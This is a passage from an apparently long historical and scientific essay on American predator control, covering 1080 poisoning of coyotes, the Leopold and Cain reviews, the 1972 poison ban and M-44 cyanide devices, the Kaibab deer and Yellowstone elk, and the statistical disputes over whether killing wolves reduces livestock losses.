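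Within two years E. R. Kalmbach of the Denver laboratory complained that the Service had discarded these guidelines. He wrote that by 1951 the stations covered about half the West, including 91% of Idaho and 83% of Utah, and that agents were using as many traps, guns and strychnine baits as before. The spacing rule seems to have held, at least on average, since 16,668 townships cover about 600,000 square miles, or roughly half the West. But it didn't limit the total number of stations. The requirement that other methods fail first should have done that, but it depended on the judgement of people who, Kalmbach thought, saw their main job as "to meet the wishes of a single industry".

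Field practice also became lax. Sheep owners moved bait stations to suit themselves, and some agents left baits out all summer. In 1953 officials in one Wyoming county bought two and a half pounds of 1080, which federal agents later estimated was enough for the whole state.

Ranchers also came to depend on the poison. In the late 1950s a member of the control staff met a rancher who had raised 7,000 lambs on open range without herders or fences and with no known losses to predators. The rancher said coyotes would have ruined anyone who tried this in 1946. Merriam had hoped in 1905 that fences would replace herders, but in some places 1080 replaced them instead. Ranchers who had let their herders go had much more to lose if the poisoning stopped.

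None of this made the agency grow. Wagner puts its workforce at about 1,500 men in the early 1940s and about 600 by 1971, and attributes the rise in spending, from $2.7 million to $8 million, mostly to wages and operating costs. He also found that 1080 use stayed fairly level from the years after its introduction until the mid-to-late 1960s. The expansion Kalmbach described was fast but stopped once the stations had spread across the range.

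The effect on other animals is harder to judge. The Service's staff argued that 1080 spared most of them, and Wagner found some support for this. In Utah, Wyoming, Montana and Colorado, hunters caught more bobcats and other small carnivores per man-year after 1080 arrived, perhaps because there were fewer coyotes to compete with. But losses that a common species can withstand can cause a rare one to decline. Wagner made an exception for rare species and called it "inconceivable" that agents had put 1080 within range of the last California condors.

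The black-footed ferret was another such species. It lives among prairie dogs and eats little else, so when the government poisoned prairie dogs to save grass, it removed the ferret's food and risked poisoning the ferret as well. Faith McNulty described the damage in a 40-page *New Yorker* article in 1970 and, Feldman reports, called 1080 "a Hiroshima-like disaster". The harm to ferrets was an unintended side effect of protecting pasture, and the species was already endangered by the time the public heard about it.

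### The Leopold Report

For most of these years nobody checked whether the killing saved sheep. Durward Allen, a former chief of wildlife research at the Service, told Wagner that he had asked repeatedly during the 1950s for money to evaluate predator control. His superiors never seriously considered it, which Wagner presumed was because the control division would have objected. The livestock industry didn't press for an evaluation either, although by Wagner's time it was paying about 60% of the cost of predator control.

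Political pressure led to the first outside review of the programme. Stewart Udall, the Secretary of the Interior, was hearing from some groups that it endangered wildlife and from ranchers that it did too little, according to the Fish and Wildlife Service's *Secretary Udall Receives Report on Predator and Rodent Control Study* (1964). He asked five wildlife experts to investigate, chaired by the zoologist A. Starker Leopold, a son of the Aldo Leopold who had called in 1920 for wolves to be exterminated. The panel was hardly hostile to the Service, since Ira Gabrielson had run both the Biological Survey and the Service, and Clarence Cottam had headed the Service's wildlife research.

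The Leopold Report, which the board delivered in March 1964, found control "considerably in excess of the amount that can be justified" by the total public interest. The board wrote that the programme had become "an end in itself". It found little evidence that poisoning protected livestock, and even less that game needed protection. Some supervisors were careful, but others would support almost any proposal that came with matching money.

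The board accepted that some control was necessary, and judged 1080 the most efficient method for the western range, and safe and humane when properly used. Its main recommendation was to confine control to the troublesome species, preferably the troublesome individuals, and to places with substantial damage. This was close to the herder's rule of acting against the offender, but the word "preferably" still allowed the old practice. The Service's 1967 policy likewise targeted the offending animal "or local depredating population", which could still mean every coyote in the neighbourhood.

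Udall accepted the report in June 1965 as a "general guidepost" and promised to keep control to the minimum required by demonstrated needs, as the Fish and Wildlife Service's *Secretary Udall Approves Changes for Predator and Rodent Control Work* (1965) announced. The division became the Division of Wildlife Services under a new head, Jack Berryman, a professor of wildlife management. Its 1967 policy was the programme's first official policy statement, issued more than fifty years after the programme began. By 1969 Berryman had replaced 26 of 33 state supervisors. His agents had cut the number of 1080 baits by 21% and strychnine by 22%, had all but given up thallium, and were trying to stop control where there were few sheep.

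Some of the reform only changed the wording, as in 1928. Staff were to write "toxicant" for poison and "removal" for killing. The programme did cut its use of poison, but the board had also asked for a permanent advisory body on which ranchers would be only one of several groups. Without one, the same people continued to request the work and pay for it.

### Wagner's nine states

In 1971 the Nixon administration appointed a second committee, under the biologist Stanley Cain, and gave it four months. Frederic Wagner, an ecologist at Utah State University and one of its seven members, examined whether killing coyotes saved sheep. He had no time to run an experiment, so he used the agency's files. He could compare states that had used very different amounts of 1080, and the years before and after the poison was introduced in the late 1940s.

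Because nobody had counted the coyotes, Wagner used an index of their abundance, dividing the number that federal hunters recorded killing in each state by the man-years they had worked, reasoning that a hunter kills more when coyotes are plentiful. The recorded kills came from guns, traps, dens and the "coyote getter", a baited tube in the ground that fired cyanide into an animal's mouth. Most coyotes that ate 1080 died out of sight and never entered the records, so the index was a rough sample of the coyotes that the poison had left alive.

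For sheep, he used the share of the flock that died each year from any cause. Ranchers only had to count their animals for this, not judge what had killed them. The table gives both series from Wagner's lecture.

| State | Coyotes killed per man-year, before 1080 | During 1080 use | Change | Sheep lost to all causes, 1940–49 | Sheep lost to all causes, 1950–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | 156 | 48 | −69% | 8.4% | 10.3% |
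| Wyoming | 178 | 86 | −52% | 7.9% | 8.4% |
| Idaho | 196 | 102 | −48% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Utah | 128 | 66 | −48% | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| Colorado | 184 | 134 | −27% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Nevada | 216 | 167 | −23% | 11.7% | 10.3% |
| Arizona | 155 | 116 | −23% | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| Texas | 153 | 149 | −3% | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| New Mexico | 83 | 106 | +29% | 10.5% | 10.8% |

(Arizona's two averages actually imply a fall of 25%, so one of Wagner's printed figures is probably wrong.)

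Coyote numbers seem to have fallen sharply in the northern states, where agents used the most 1080, and hardly at all in Texas and New Mexico. Total sheep losses barely changed, averaging 9.6% in the 1940s and 9.4% afterwards. Montana had the steepest fall in coyotes and lost a larger share of its sheep. Across the nine states, the correlation between the change in the coyote index and the change in sheep losses is almost zero.

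Total losses also limit how much coyotes could have taken. From 1924 to 1970, they averaged about 8% to 11% in every state, including deaths from disease, weather, poisonous plants and bad births. Wagner thought the best estimate of losses to predators alone came from a survey of Utah ranchers for 1968–69, which put them at about 3%.

Recorded losses to predators, however, had dropped in Utah, Wyoming and Colorado in the late 1940s, just as coyote numbers did, and in Utah they fell by roughly half. Wagner offered three ways to reconcile this with the flat totals. One or both sets of figures could be wrong. Predators might have taken so few sheep that halving the number hardly changed the total. Or coyotes might often have taken sheep that would have died anyway. He could not choose between them. Utah's total did fall by 1.7 percentage points, which would fit a real saving of sheep, but Montana's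 rose by 1.9 points, so changes of that size are weak evidence.

The answer affected whether predator control was worth its cost. Its defenders compared that cost, about $356,000 a year in Utah, with the value of the sheep that predators killed, over $1 million. Wagner pointed out that these sheep had died despite the control, so their value couldn't be a benefit of it. The cost should have been compared with the value of the sheep that control saved. If control saved 1% of Utah's sheep, it roughly broke even.

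Losses also varied widely around the 3% average. In the Utah survey, 80% of ranchers lost 50 or fewer ewes and lambs per 1,000 ewes, while a few lost more than 200. Utah had perhaps 300 to 400 sheep ranchers, so 60 to 80 of them would have lost more than 50 per 1,000 in any one year. This explains how honest ranchers could fill a meeting with stories of ruin even though the typical loss was small. The uneven losses also suggest that poisoning half the West was poorly suited to the problem, because most of the bait stations would have been protecting flocks in little danger.

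Coyotes breed fast enough to replace most of what hunters kill. Let N be the number of coyotes before the breeding season, b the number of young born per coyote, and m the share of old and young together that die over the year. The next year's number is

N′ = N(1 + b)(1 − m),

which stays level when m = b/(1 + b). A Utah litter averages about six. If every female breeds, b is 3 and three-quarters of all coyotes must die each year just to stop the population growing. Wagner put actual deaths in northern Utah at 60% to 65% a year, which implies that a level population was producing only 1.5 to 1.9 young per coyote. When killing thins the population, the survivors have more food and more of the young females breed. Then b rises, and so does the share that must die to keep numbers down.

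Hunters were not killing nearly that many. Wagner estimated that one Utah county had 2,800 coyotes and counted 743, about a quarter, that bounty hunters and federal agents had killed in a year. Some of those would have died anyway. Killing at that rate can hold the population at a lower level, as 1080 apparently did in the north, but only if it continues every year. In 1930 the Survey had told Congress that costs would fall drastically after one intensive campaign. Given how coyotes breed, the campaign could never have brought costs down that way without wiping them out.

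Wagner's data have serious limits, most of which he admitted. Coyote numbers rise and fall over 10 to 15 years with the supply of rabbits and other food, regardless of hunting. He couldn't measure the effect of killing individual offenders, because no one would leave a coyote in the flock for comparison. Men hauling horsemeat to bait stations also had less time to set traps, so the recorded kills in his index would fall even if coyote numbers did not, and they would fall most in the states with the most 1080. In Utah, at least, the number of coyotes that private hunters turned in for bounties followed the same trend, which makes the decline there more believable.

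The strongest evidence for control came from a 1974 study in which University of Montana researchers followed about 800 ewes and 1,255 lambs on pasture from spring to early November with no coyote control. Veterinarians examined the dead animals. Coyotes had killed 399, nearly all lambs, according to Dale Wade, a wildlife specialist who described the study to a livestock meeting in 1975. This was one flock, and losses of that size can't have been typical, but a rancher in the unlucky minority might face them. Wagner himself wanted government hunters to keep going after coyotes that attacked flocks.

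### The ban of 1972

The Cain Report went further than Leopold's. It condemned reducing coyote numbers generally to protect sheep, as well as the cooperative funding dating from 1918. It called for removing only offending animals, without poison. Wagner preferred to start with a trial in which ranchers in three or four states would give up poison for five years and insure their sheep against death from any cause. He estimated that $2 a head would cover Utah's entire losses. Insurance would have protected ranchers' income directly, without anyone having to identify which coyote had killed a sheep.

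The public was already paying attention in 1971, when hikers found about two dozen dead eagles in a Wyoming canyon and the Senate held hearings within weeks. The committee's draft went to the White House's environmental council, whose scientific adviser circulated it under tight security so that the woolgrowers could not mobilise their allies in Congress. The woolgrowers learned of the ban when Nixon announced it on 8 February 1972. His order barred federal employees from poisoning predators, and anyone from doing so on federal land, except in emergencies. A month later the Environmental Protection Agency cancelled the registrations of strychnine, cyanide and 1080 for use against predators.

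Dunlap concludes that the government had little more scientific evidence in 1972 than in 1964. No one had shown that the programme was worth its cost or proved that it seriously harmed other species. But by 1972 more voters cared about the issue, and there were new agencies that did not answer to western congressmen. The biggest restriction in the programme's history therefore owed little to the programme's results, which hardly anyone had measured.

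That July, the House voted 277 to 74 to pass a bill that would have written the ban into law and repealed the 1931 Act. A House committee had added an exception for poison that was "essential" to prevent major damage to livestock in specific areas, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Federal Animal Damage Control Act of 1972* (1972). The exception resembled the 1947 rule, which reserved 1080 for serious cases and failed within two years. The bill never became law, so the 1931 Act stayed in force.

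The ban changed the Service's methods more than its goal. With extra money, the Service turned to shooting coyotes from aircraft. It told Senator James McClure in a February 1975 letter that its recorded kill had stayed about the same, but that the totals from before and after the ban weren't comparable because the earlier one left out most poisoned coyotes. It added that only a reduction in losses, not the number of animals killed, would measure success. Ranchers had warned that a ban would destroy them. The national flock had been shrinking by 5.0% a year before the ban, and shrank by 5.3% in 1972 and 6.7% in 1973. Two years are too few to tell whether the ban made any difference.

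### Cyanide returns

The restrictions began to loosen in June 1973, when the Environmental Protection Agency allowed emergency use of the M-44, a spring-loaded successor to the coyote getter. An agent stakes it in the ground with bait on top, and when an animal bites, the spring throws cyanide into its mouth. In the areas where agents used it that summer, losses fell from an average of 3.2% beforehand to 0.4% afterwards. But agents had chosen areas where losses were high and were also killing coyotes by other means, so the drop doesn't show what the M-44 achieved. In its own report, the Interior Department judged the M-44 ineffective in 41% of the areas and the only effective method in 13%.

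President Ford amended Nixon's order in July 1975 to allow wider experiments on federal land. A White House paper argued that cyanide breaks down quickly and doesn't poison scavengers, and that with selective devices "only actively predating animals would be killed". That was a fair description of one device under test, a poison-filled sheep collar that burst when a coyote bit the neck. But the M-44 kills any animal that bites the bait, whether or not it has attacked livestock. Between June and October 1973, M-44s killed 119 foxes as well as 573 coyotes. Under Reagan, the woolgrowers won back limited use of 1080, though not the old network of stations.

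M-44s remained in use for decades. In 2017 one injured a boy and killed his dog on public land near their home in Idaho. In November 2023 the Bureau of Land Management banned the devices from the 245 million acres it manages. However, less than 1% of the M-44s that federal agents used in 2022 were on that land, according to AVMA's *BLM bans cyanide bombs on public lands amid safety concerns*.

On 15 April 2026 the Bureau replaced the ban with an agreement to consider M-44s "case-by-case", as E&E News reported in *BLM, USDA agree to renew use of ‘cyanide bombs’*. The agreement requires an environmental review that covers the use of such pesticides. Humane World Action Fund (2026), which opposes the devices, concedes that the agreement does not explicitly authorise them. The Center for Humane Economy objects in *Trump Administration Resurrects Archaic Poison Bombs No One Wants* that officials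 made the change through an internal memorandum, with no chance for the public to comment.

### Wildlife Services in 2025

The programme, now called Wildlife Services, is back in the Department of Agriculture, and coyotes are only part of its work. Its parent agency, APHIS, reports that in fiscal year 2025 staff encountered 28.1 million animals that were causing or threatening damage. They drove off 89.7% of them and killed about 2.83 million, of which 86.7% belonged to invasive species. Protecting agriculture took a third of the budget. More went to human health and safety, which includes keeping birds away from aircraft, and some went to protecting endangered species.

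APHIS argues that it acts on requests for help, that its staff also use guard dogs, electric fences and flags along pasture edges, and that such methods can't resolve every conflict. The share of animals driven off is high, but it combines all species, so it doesn't show how often staff frighten a coyote away instead of shooting it. Cooperators still supply 47.4% of the money. They now include airports, businesses and other government agencies as well as ranchers, so that share is a weaker measure of the livestock industry's influence than it was in 1940.

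Opponents focus on the native animals killed. The Center for Biological Diversity's *“Cyanide Bombs” Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025, Data Shows* (2026) counts 375,616 in the same federal data, including 324 gray wolves, and more than 2,458 animals that staff killed unintentionally, among them 518 river otters. Collette Adkins, the group's carnivore director, argues that ranchers have little reason to prevent conflicts, for example by clearing away dead livestock, when they can call in hunters at public expense. The rancher who gave up herders for 1080 is an older example of the same incentive, though prevention might still not be enough for the few who suffer the worst losses.

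M-44s killed 4,664 animals in 2024 and 202 in 2025. The ban on the Bureau's land can't account for much of that fall, since it was already in force in 2024 and covered few of the devices. The fall made little difference to coyotes overall, because Wildlife Services still killed 61,266 of them in 2025, about 300 for every animal killed by cyanide. According to Dunlap, the programme was killing between 60,000 and 100,000 a year around the time of Nixon's ban.

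## Predators killed to protect deer and elk: the Kaibab Plateau and Yellowstone

A rancher who loses fewer lambs to coyotes can sell the extra ones before the flock outgrows its pasture, but extra wild deer stay on the range. If predators have been limiting a herd, killing the predators leaves more deer eating the same plants, and the herd may eventually run short of food. Protection would then have harmed the deer it was meant to help. The two best-known examples are the Kaibab Plateau, a forested tableland north of the Grand Canyon in Arizona, and Yellowstone National Park, where the protected animals were mainly elk.

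### The Kaibab deer

In 1906 the federal government made the Kaibab Plateau a game preserve, which ended legal deer hunting there until the mid-1920s. Theodore Roosevelt personally hired a game warden, Jim Owens, to kill whatever might eat deer, as Trudeau recounts in *An Environmental History of the Kane and Two Mile Ranches in Arizona* (2006). Officials thought about 100 mountain lions lived there in 1907, but Owens had killed 119 by 1910, so either the estimate was low or new lions kept replacing the dead ones. Hunters from the Biological Survey joined him in 1916. By 1931 the government had sponsored the killing of 674 to 781 lions, about 30 wolves, at least 5,000 coyotes and at least 500 bobcats on the plateau and the land around it.

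The deer multiplied, but nobody knows by how much. Nautilus' *What the Deer Are Telling Us* gives the usual version, in which the herd peaked at 100,000 in 1924 and 60% of the deer starved in the next two years. The forest supervisor's estimates were far lower, rising from 4,000 deer in 1906 to about 30,000 in 1923 and staying there until 1929, with no crash. According to a reference article from EBSCO, these are the only figures with any continuity over the period. A herd of 4,000 would have needed to grow by about 13% a year to reach the supervisor's total, and by about 20% a year to reach 100,000 by 1924. Deer can breed fast enough for either, so the required growth rate doesn't rule out the larger number.

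The damage to the range is better documented than the number of deer. Two investigators reported in 1923 that deer had browsed the aspen, white fir and several shrubs very heavily, and they doubted that any aspen under three feet tall was left. The forest supervisor, Walter Mann, apparently offered a dollar to anyone who could find an aspen less than a foot tall. In 1924 a committee that included both the Audubon Societies and livestock breeders toured the plateau and called its condition deplorable. According to Trudeau, the herd shrank by tens of thousands within two years because of drought, the return of hunting and competition with livestock.

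The damage was also uneven. D. I. Rasmussen, who published a study of the herd in 1941, found one of his sites severely browsed and another, at the northern end of the plateau, hardly touched. At Sowats Point the deer killed 80% to 90% of the cliffrose, a shrub they eat in winter, and photographs of that spot became a standard illustration of the whole disaster. The historian Christian Young later suggested that deep snow had trapped deer in such places until spring.

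### Caughley's objection and the missing aspens

In 1970 the ecologist Graeme Caughley challenged the Kaibab story in a paper mainly about Himalayan thar, goat-like animals introduced to New Zealand. They had multiplied rapidly there, although the country had no native land predators to remove. Caughley argued that the Kaibab deer counts were too poor to support the story, and that the story ignored the removal of sheep and cattle, which would have left more food for deer. EBSCO also reports that the herd grew while both predators and livestock were declining.

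The livestock records support him for the early years. In 1897 one company ran an estimated 33,000 cattle on the plateau and in the valley beside it. In 1909 the government set a limit of 14,000 cattle and 7,500 sheep for the Kaibab, although trespassing cattle may have doubled the real number. These reductions came at the right time to help the deer. But cattle numbers began rising again in 1915, while the deer were still increasing. The next big cut, to 5,685 cattle and 3,650 sheep, came only in 1923, and Trudeau attributes it largely to the damage the deer had already done. The drop in livestock can help explain why the deer began to increase, but it doesn't explain as well why they kept increasing.

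Young raised a different doubt, about the predators. He calculated that Owens had killed fewer than one lion a week, some of them away from the plateau. That rate could still matter, because even one lion every two weeks is 26 a year, or about a quarter of a population of 100. His point about location is stronger, because a lion killed elsewhere may never have hunted Kaibab deer.

After Caughley and others criticized the story, it almost disappeared from teaching. Binkley, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *Bringing back the Kaibab deer story*, proposed a test that did not depend on deer counts. Deer eat young aspens, so if the herd had been as destructive as people said, few of the aspens growing on the plateau today should date from the 1920s. The team dated the trees and found about a tenth as many from that decade as they would otherwise have expected. They found another gap from 1953 to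 1962, after a second surge in deer.

Livestock also eat aspen, but they probably didn't cause the gap in aspen ages in the 1920s. Many aspens date from the 1880s and 1890s, when there were far more sheep and cattle in the region (though the end of regular ground fires also helped young trees then). The tree ages are good evidence that deer overbrowsed the plateau, but they don't show whether there were 30,000 deer or 100,000, or why there were so many.

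### Killing predators to keep a park unimpaired

The law that created the National Park Service in 1916 required it to leave the parks "unimpaired" for future generations. It also allowed the Service to destroy animals "detrimental to the use" of a park. In the National Park Service's *Preserving Nature in the National Parks*, the historian Richard Sellars describes how officials combined these provisions by treating predators as impairments, which made killing them a way of preserving the parks.

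Horace Albright, who became the Service's director in 1929, defined a predator as any animal that ate those that "add so much to the pleasure of park visitors". The list of undesirable predators at times included foxes, badgers, mink, weasels, otters and martens as well as wolves and cougars. In Yellowstone, rangers destroyed pelican eggs to protect trout for anglers. In 1926, otters were killed at one of the park's lakes for eating trout, some of which were probably not native to the lake. Rangers could often sell some of the pelts, which gave them a personal reason to keep hunting.

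The Crater Lake Institute's *Proceedings of the First Park Naturalists' Training Conference* (1929) records a speaker who made the same argument about visitors, saying that deer and antelope had more popular value than predators that people seldom saw. The same speaker blamed the killing of cougars for the trouble on the Kaibab, so park staff already knew of the risk.

Yellowstone's superintendents had been calling for predator control long before 1916. The biologist Adolph Murie collected their reasons in the National Park Service's *Ecology of the Coyote in the Yellowstone*. In 1889 the superintendent wanted the carnivores exterminated because they had increased along with the other animals. A year later he reported that elk seemed to fill the open country to capacity, but also complained that they had too few calves. In 1904 hunters with dogs killed 15 cougars, although the game was doing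 well. One superintendent expressed doubt in 1909 after seeing deer chase coyotes, but the park killed 270 coyotes three years later.

The official totals from 1904 to 1935 include 4,352 coyotes and 132 wolves. Coyotes remained common enough for the park to kill 110 in the final year, compared with 99 in the 1907 report. Wolves did not recover. The record shows no wolf kills after 1923, but rangers killed two pups in 1926. Those were the last known wolf killings in the park before people reintroduced the species.

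The superintendents reported on the condition of the game every year, but they never used those reports to decide when to stop killing predators. The killing continued even when the reports were good, and some superintendents recommended control simply because predators had become numerous.

In 1922 the superintendents agreed to kill predators only when they threatened the "natural balance", but each could decide for himself when they did. The narrower policy Albright announced in 1931 protected predators as part of the parks' wildlife and let staff kill them only when they were "actually found making serious inroads" on animals that needed special protection. By then wolves and cougars had disappeared from several parks.

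### Rangers shoot the elk

Yellowstone already had a surplus of elk before the final campaign to protect them by killing the park's wolves. The park began trapping elk to restock other places in 1913, two years before the first wolf kills in Murie's table. During the hard winters of 1916–17 and 1919–20, rangers fed hay to the elk while hunters kept killing wolves.

This timing also means that the last wolf killings can't have started the surplus. Earlier poisoning had made wolves scarce by 1880, and the park had banned hunting and expelled the Indigenous people who had hunted there. As ranches and hunters occupied the lower valleys outside the park, elk that had once wintered there learned to stay inside. *National Parks, Science and the 1963 Leopold Report* describes all these changes and how the elk then affected the vegetation. The elk ate young aspens faster than new ones could grow,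 and they ate the willows that beavers needed. With fewer beavers building dams, wetlands shrank and the willows declined further.

Yellowstone rangers began shooting elk in 1934. Over the next 27 years they shot 8,825 and moved 5,765 elsewhere, while hunters outside the park shot 40,745. This removed about 2,000 elk a year, but the herd still numbered 10,000 in 1961, twice what scientists at Montana State University thought the range could support. In the winter of 1961–62, helicopters drove elk towards lines of riflemen, who killed 4,309. One ranger later called it "just plain slaughter" and never aimed a rifle again.

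The public outcry led to a review of park wildlife by A. Starker Leopold, who would chair the predator-control board the following year. *Wildlife Management in the National Parks* (1963) recommended stronger protection for predators but warned that predation alone could seldom control elk or deer. It called for trained staff to continue shooting where other methods failed. The Park Service stopped the shooting in 1967 because it was unpopular, and by the 1980s there were about twice as many elk as in 1961. The increase suggests that the shooting had been limiting the herd, and predators that killed as many elk might have done the same.

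### Aldo Leopold changes his mind

Starker's father, Aldo Leopold, had called for extermination in a speech in 1920, but by 1944 he was arguing that Yellowstone should have wolves. His essay "Thinking Like a Mountain" is the most famous account of the change. As a young man he had assumed that fewer wolves meant more deer and no wolves would mean a hunter's paradise. Then he and his companions shot a wolf, and he watched it die. He came to suspect that a mountain lives "in mortal fear of its deer" (quoted in Nautilus).

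The shooting probably took place in 1909, eleven years before his speech, so it can't have changed his mind by itself. The evidence that seems to have mattered most came in the 1930s. In Germany he saw forests without large predators where managers kept so many deer that they badly damaged the trees. In the mountains of northern Mexico he found wolves and cougars still common, deer plentiful but not excessive, and the vegetation healthy. The Kaibab fitted the same pattern.

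Leopold and his colleagues then gathered records from more than 100 deer and elk ranges in the United States to see whether the pattern held elsewhere. In 1947 they reported that sudden surges in deer and elk numbers had followed the loss of wolves or cougars. They knew of no such surges in Mexico and only two in Canada, where most areas still had these predators. They concluded there was "a strong presumption" that excessive predator control made surges more likely.

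That was a fair description of the evidence. Comparing many ranges guards against the quirks of a single plateau, but ranges that had lost their wolves had usually also gained ranches, roads and game laws. In the West, most of the surges came between 1935 and 1945, a decade or more after federal hunters had killed most of the remaining wolves. This order fits Leopold's explanation, but the delay means that other causes are also possible.

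### The return of the wolves

In 1995 and 1996, federal biologists released 31 Canadian wolves in Yellowstone. Researchers could then look for a *trophic cascade*, in which a predator affects plants through the animals that eat them. Wolves may reduce browsing by killing elk or by making them avoid certain places. Willows and aspens can then grow taller, and beavers may return to the streams. The northern herd shrank from 17,000 elk in 1995 to fewer than 2,000 by 2012, according to Mountain Journal's *Have Wolves Saved Aspen Trees in Yellowstone National Park*. But cougars and bears were also increasing, and people were hunting elk outside the park.

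In the longest experiment on what was limiting willow growth, begun in 2001, researchers from Colorado State University fenced some willows to keep elk out and built imitation beaver dams to raise the water table. They compared plants with either change, both or neither. By 2016, willows with both a fence and extra water were three times as tall as those with neither, as a photograph in *Apex predators not a quick fix for restoring ecosystems, 20-year study finds* (2024) illustrates. N. Thompson Hobbs, David Cooper and their colleagues concluded that the trophic cascade from wolves to willows was fairly weak. Without beaver dams, streams had cut deeper into their beds and the groundwater had dropped out of reach of many willows. Returning the wolves did not reverse this change, which their removal had helped to cause.

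Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025), in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, used the same team's height measurements and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. At 25 unfenced sites, the average willow grew from 92 cm in 2001 to 192 cm in 2020. They converted each height h, in metres, into a crown volume V, the space that the plant's branches and leaves take up, using the formula

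ln V = 3.2511 ln h − 1.1763.

Average volume rose from 0.3 to 4.8 cubic metres, an increase of about 1,500%. The log response ratio, log₁₀(V₂₀₂₀/V₂₀₀₁), used to compare this increase with other ecosystems, was 1.21. The paper first ranked this above 82% of the ratios in a worldwide survey of cascades, but a later correction raised the share to about 98%.

Much of that increase comes from the formula. Volume rises with roughly the cube of height, so a willow that grows from 92 to 192 cm ends up with about eleven times its original volume. The average rises further because the tallest plants add so much volume. The formula is reasonable for a shrub that keeps its shape as it grows, but the 1,500% increase in volume corresponds to a little more than a doubling in height.

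In *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade*, MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues (2025) called the formula circular because it predicts volume from height, and the volumes used to develop it were themselves calculated from height. This objection is partly overstated, because the formula's developers also measured each plant's width, and the exponent of 3.25 reflects that taller willows were also wider. But nobody had measured the widths of the willows in the criticized study, and the developers had warned against using the formula on moderately or heavily browsed plants.

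The sampling is a more serious problem. Researchers measured 22 of the 25 plots in 2020, and only three of those had measurements from 2001. Plots added later might have had taller willows all along, which would exaggerate the growth in height as well as volume.

One of Ripple and colleagues' own examples also fits the Colorado State explanation. At a site on Blacktail Deer Creek in 2020, willows averaged 165 cm outside the fence and 195 cm inside it. Ripple and colleagues took the small difference as a sign that elk were no longer suppressing the unfenced plants. But the fenced willows were only 195 cm tall after nearly twenty years without browsing, so something other than elk, perhaps a lack of water, may have been limiting both groups.

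A similar dispute followed over aspens. Painter, Beschta and Ripple (2025) reported in *Changing aspen stand structure following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone* that sapling density had increased 152-fold since 1997–98. The first survey had found no saplings in any of its plots, so they added half a sapling per plot to avoid dividing by zero, and calculated a baseline of 9.6 saplings per hectare. MacNulty, Brice and colleagues found an error in that calculation in *Overstating trophic cascade strength following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*. Half a sapling in a 0.006-hectare plot is 83.3 per hectare. With the correct baseline, the increase is 1,460/83.3, or 17.5-fold.

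Even the corrected ratio depends on the arbitrary half sapling, so the counts themselves are more informative. The average rose from zero to 1,460 saplings per hectare, but more than half the plots still had none, and the top fifth accounted for 79% of the average. Among the 87 stands, 43% had at least one new small tree and 25% had five or more. Aspens were recovering well in some places and hardly at all in others. MacNulty and colleagues accept that a cascade occurred, and the remaining disagreement is over how strong it was and how much of it was due to wolves.

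### How the protected herds fared

There is good evidence in both places that the herds damaged the plants they ate. On the Kaibab, the ages of the aspens confirm what witnesses described in the 1920s. In Yellowstone, Ripple and colleagues and their critics agree that heavy browsing by elk suppressed the willows and aspens, and that the loss of large predators contributed. How much that loss contributed is less certain, because livestock, hunting bans and the loss of winter range also changed the number of deer and elk or where they fed.

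According to EBSCO, there is reasonable evidence that some Kaibab deer starved, but not that 60% did. In Yellowstone, the agency that had killed wolves to protect elk later shot thousands of elk.

Neither case shows that killing predators left fewer deer or elk than before. If 60% of 100,000 Kaibab deer did die, 40,000 remained, ten times the estimate for 1906. By the forest supervisor's lower figures, the herd was still more than seven times its original size. A warden whose only goal was more deer could have called the programme a success, even though the young aspens were gone.

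## Does killing wolves protect livestock? Evidence since 1987

Wagner had to judge coyote control without knowing how many coyotes there were. Researchers studying wolves in the northern Rocky Mountains have had better records, because government biologists tracked that population almost from its beginning. Montana had about ten wolves in 1987. By 2012, Montana, Idaho and Wyoming together had nearly 1,600. Federal reports listed how many wolves people had killed to protect livestock, and how many cattle and sheep wolves had killed, in each state and year. If fewer wolves mean fewer dead livestock, the effect should be visible in those reports.

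### One set of records, opposite answers

Wielgus and Peebles (2014), in *Effects of Wolf Mortality on Livestock Depredations*, found that for each additional wolf people killed in one year, cattle losses the next year were 5% to 6% higher and sheep losses 4% higher. Losses fell only when people killed more than about a quarter of the wolves in a year. Wielgus and Peebles suggested that killing may break up packs and leave more breeding pairs, which have to hunt near their dens and so take more livestock.

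The 5% figure is less general than it sounds. Let K be the number of wolves killed in a state and B the number of breeding pairs there. In their best model for cattle, the next year's expected losses are proportional to

exp(0.0508K + 0.0798B − 0.00134KB).

Each additional wolf killed therefore changes the logarithm of livestock losses by 0.0508 − 0.00134B, where B is the number of breeding pairs in the state. Losses increase by about 5% only in a state with no breeding pairs. The increase is under 4% with ten pairs, and above 38 pairs more killing is associated with lower losses.

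A bigger problem is that nearly everything in the data increased over time. Wolves in the three states killed three cattle and no sheep in 1995, and 184 cattle and 461 sheep in 2012. The number of wolves that people killed also rose steeply over that period. Even if killing wolves had no effect on livestock losses, years with many dead wolves would still come just before years with many dead cattle, because both came late in the period, when wolves were most numerous. Wielgus and Peebles included the number of breeding pairs in their cattle models, but no variable for the passage of time.

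Poudyal, Baral and Asah (2016), in *Wolf Lethal Control and Livestock Depredations*, added a straight-line trend and the previous year's figures, and the result reversed. Each wolf killed was associated with 1.9% fewer cattle and 3.4% fewer sheep lost the next year. Sheep losses in the same year were 2.2% higher per wolf killed, but agencies kill wolves in response to attacks, so they will usually kill more wolves in years with many attacks.

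Kompaniyets and Evans (2017), in *Modeling the relationship between wolf control and cattle depredation*, objected to the straight-line trend because wolf numbers had grown slowly, then fast, then levelled off, and the states differed. When they included each state and a curved trend in the model that Poudyal and colleagues had used, killing more wolves was again associated with higher later losses. The straight line may have produced the apparent benefit. In this type of model, a straight-line trend assumes that losses grow by a fixed percentage every year, so it predicts too many dead cattle for the final years, when growth had slowed. People were also killing the most wolves in those years, which makes the gap between predicted and actual losses look like a result of the killing.

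| Analysis | Allowance for time | Cattle losses with each additional wolf killed |
|---|---|---|
| Wielgus and Peebles | None | 5–6% higher the next year |
| Poudyal and colleagues | Straight-line trend, plus the previous year's figures | 1.9% lower the next year |
| Kompaniyets and Evans | A separate curve for each state | Higher in the same year at first, lower from about 2010 |

Kompaniyets and Evans think the extra losses in the early years came from a growing wolf population, which attacked more cattle and so led agencies to kill more wolves. In their account, the killing didn't cause those losses, and it began to reduce losses only once the population had nearly stopped growing. Theirs is the most plausible of the three interpretations, but their model compares killing and losses within the same year, so it can't separate the effect of the killing from the attacks that prompted it.

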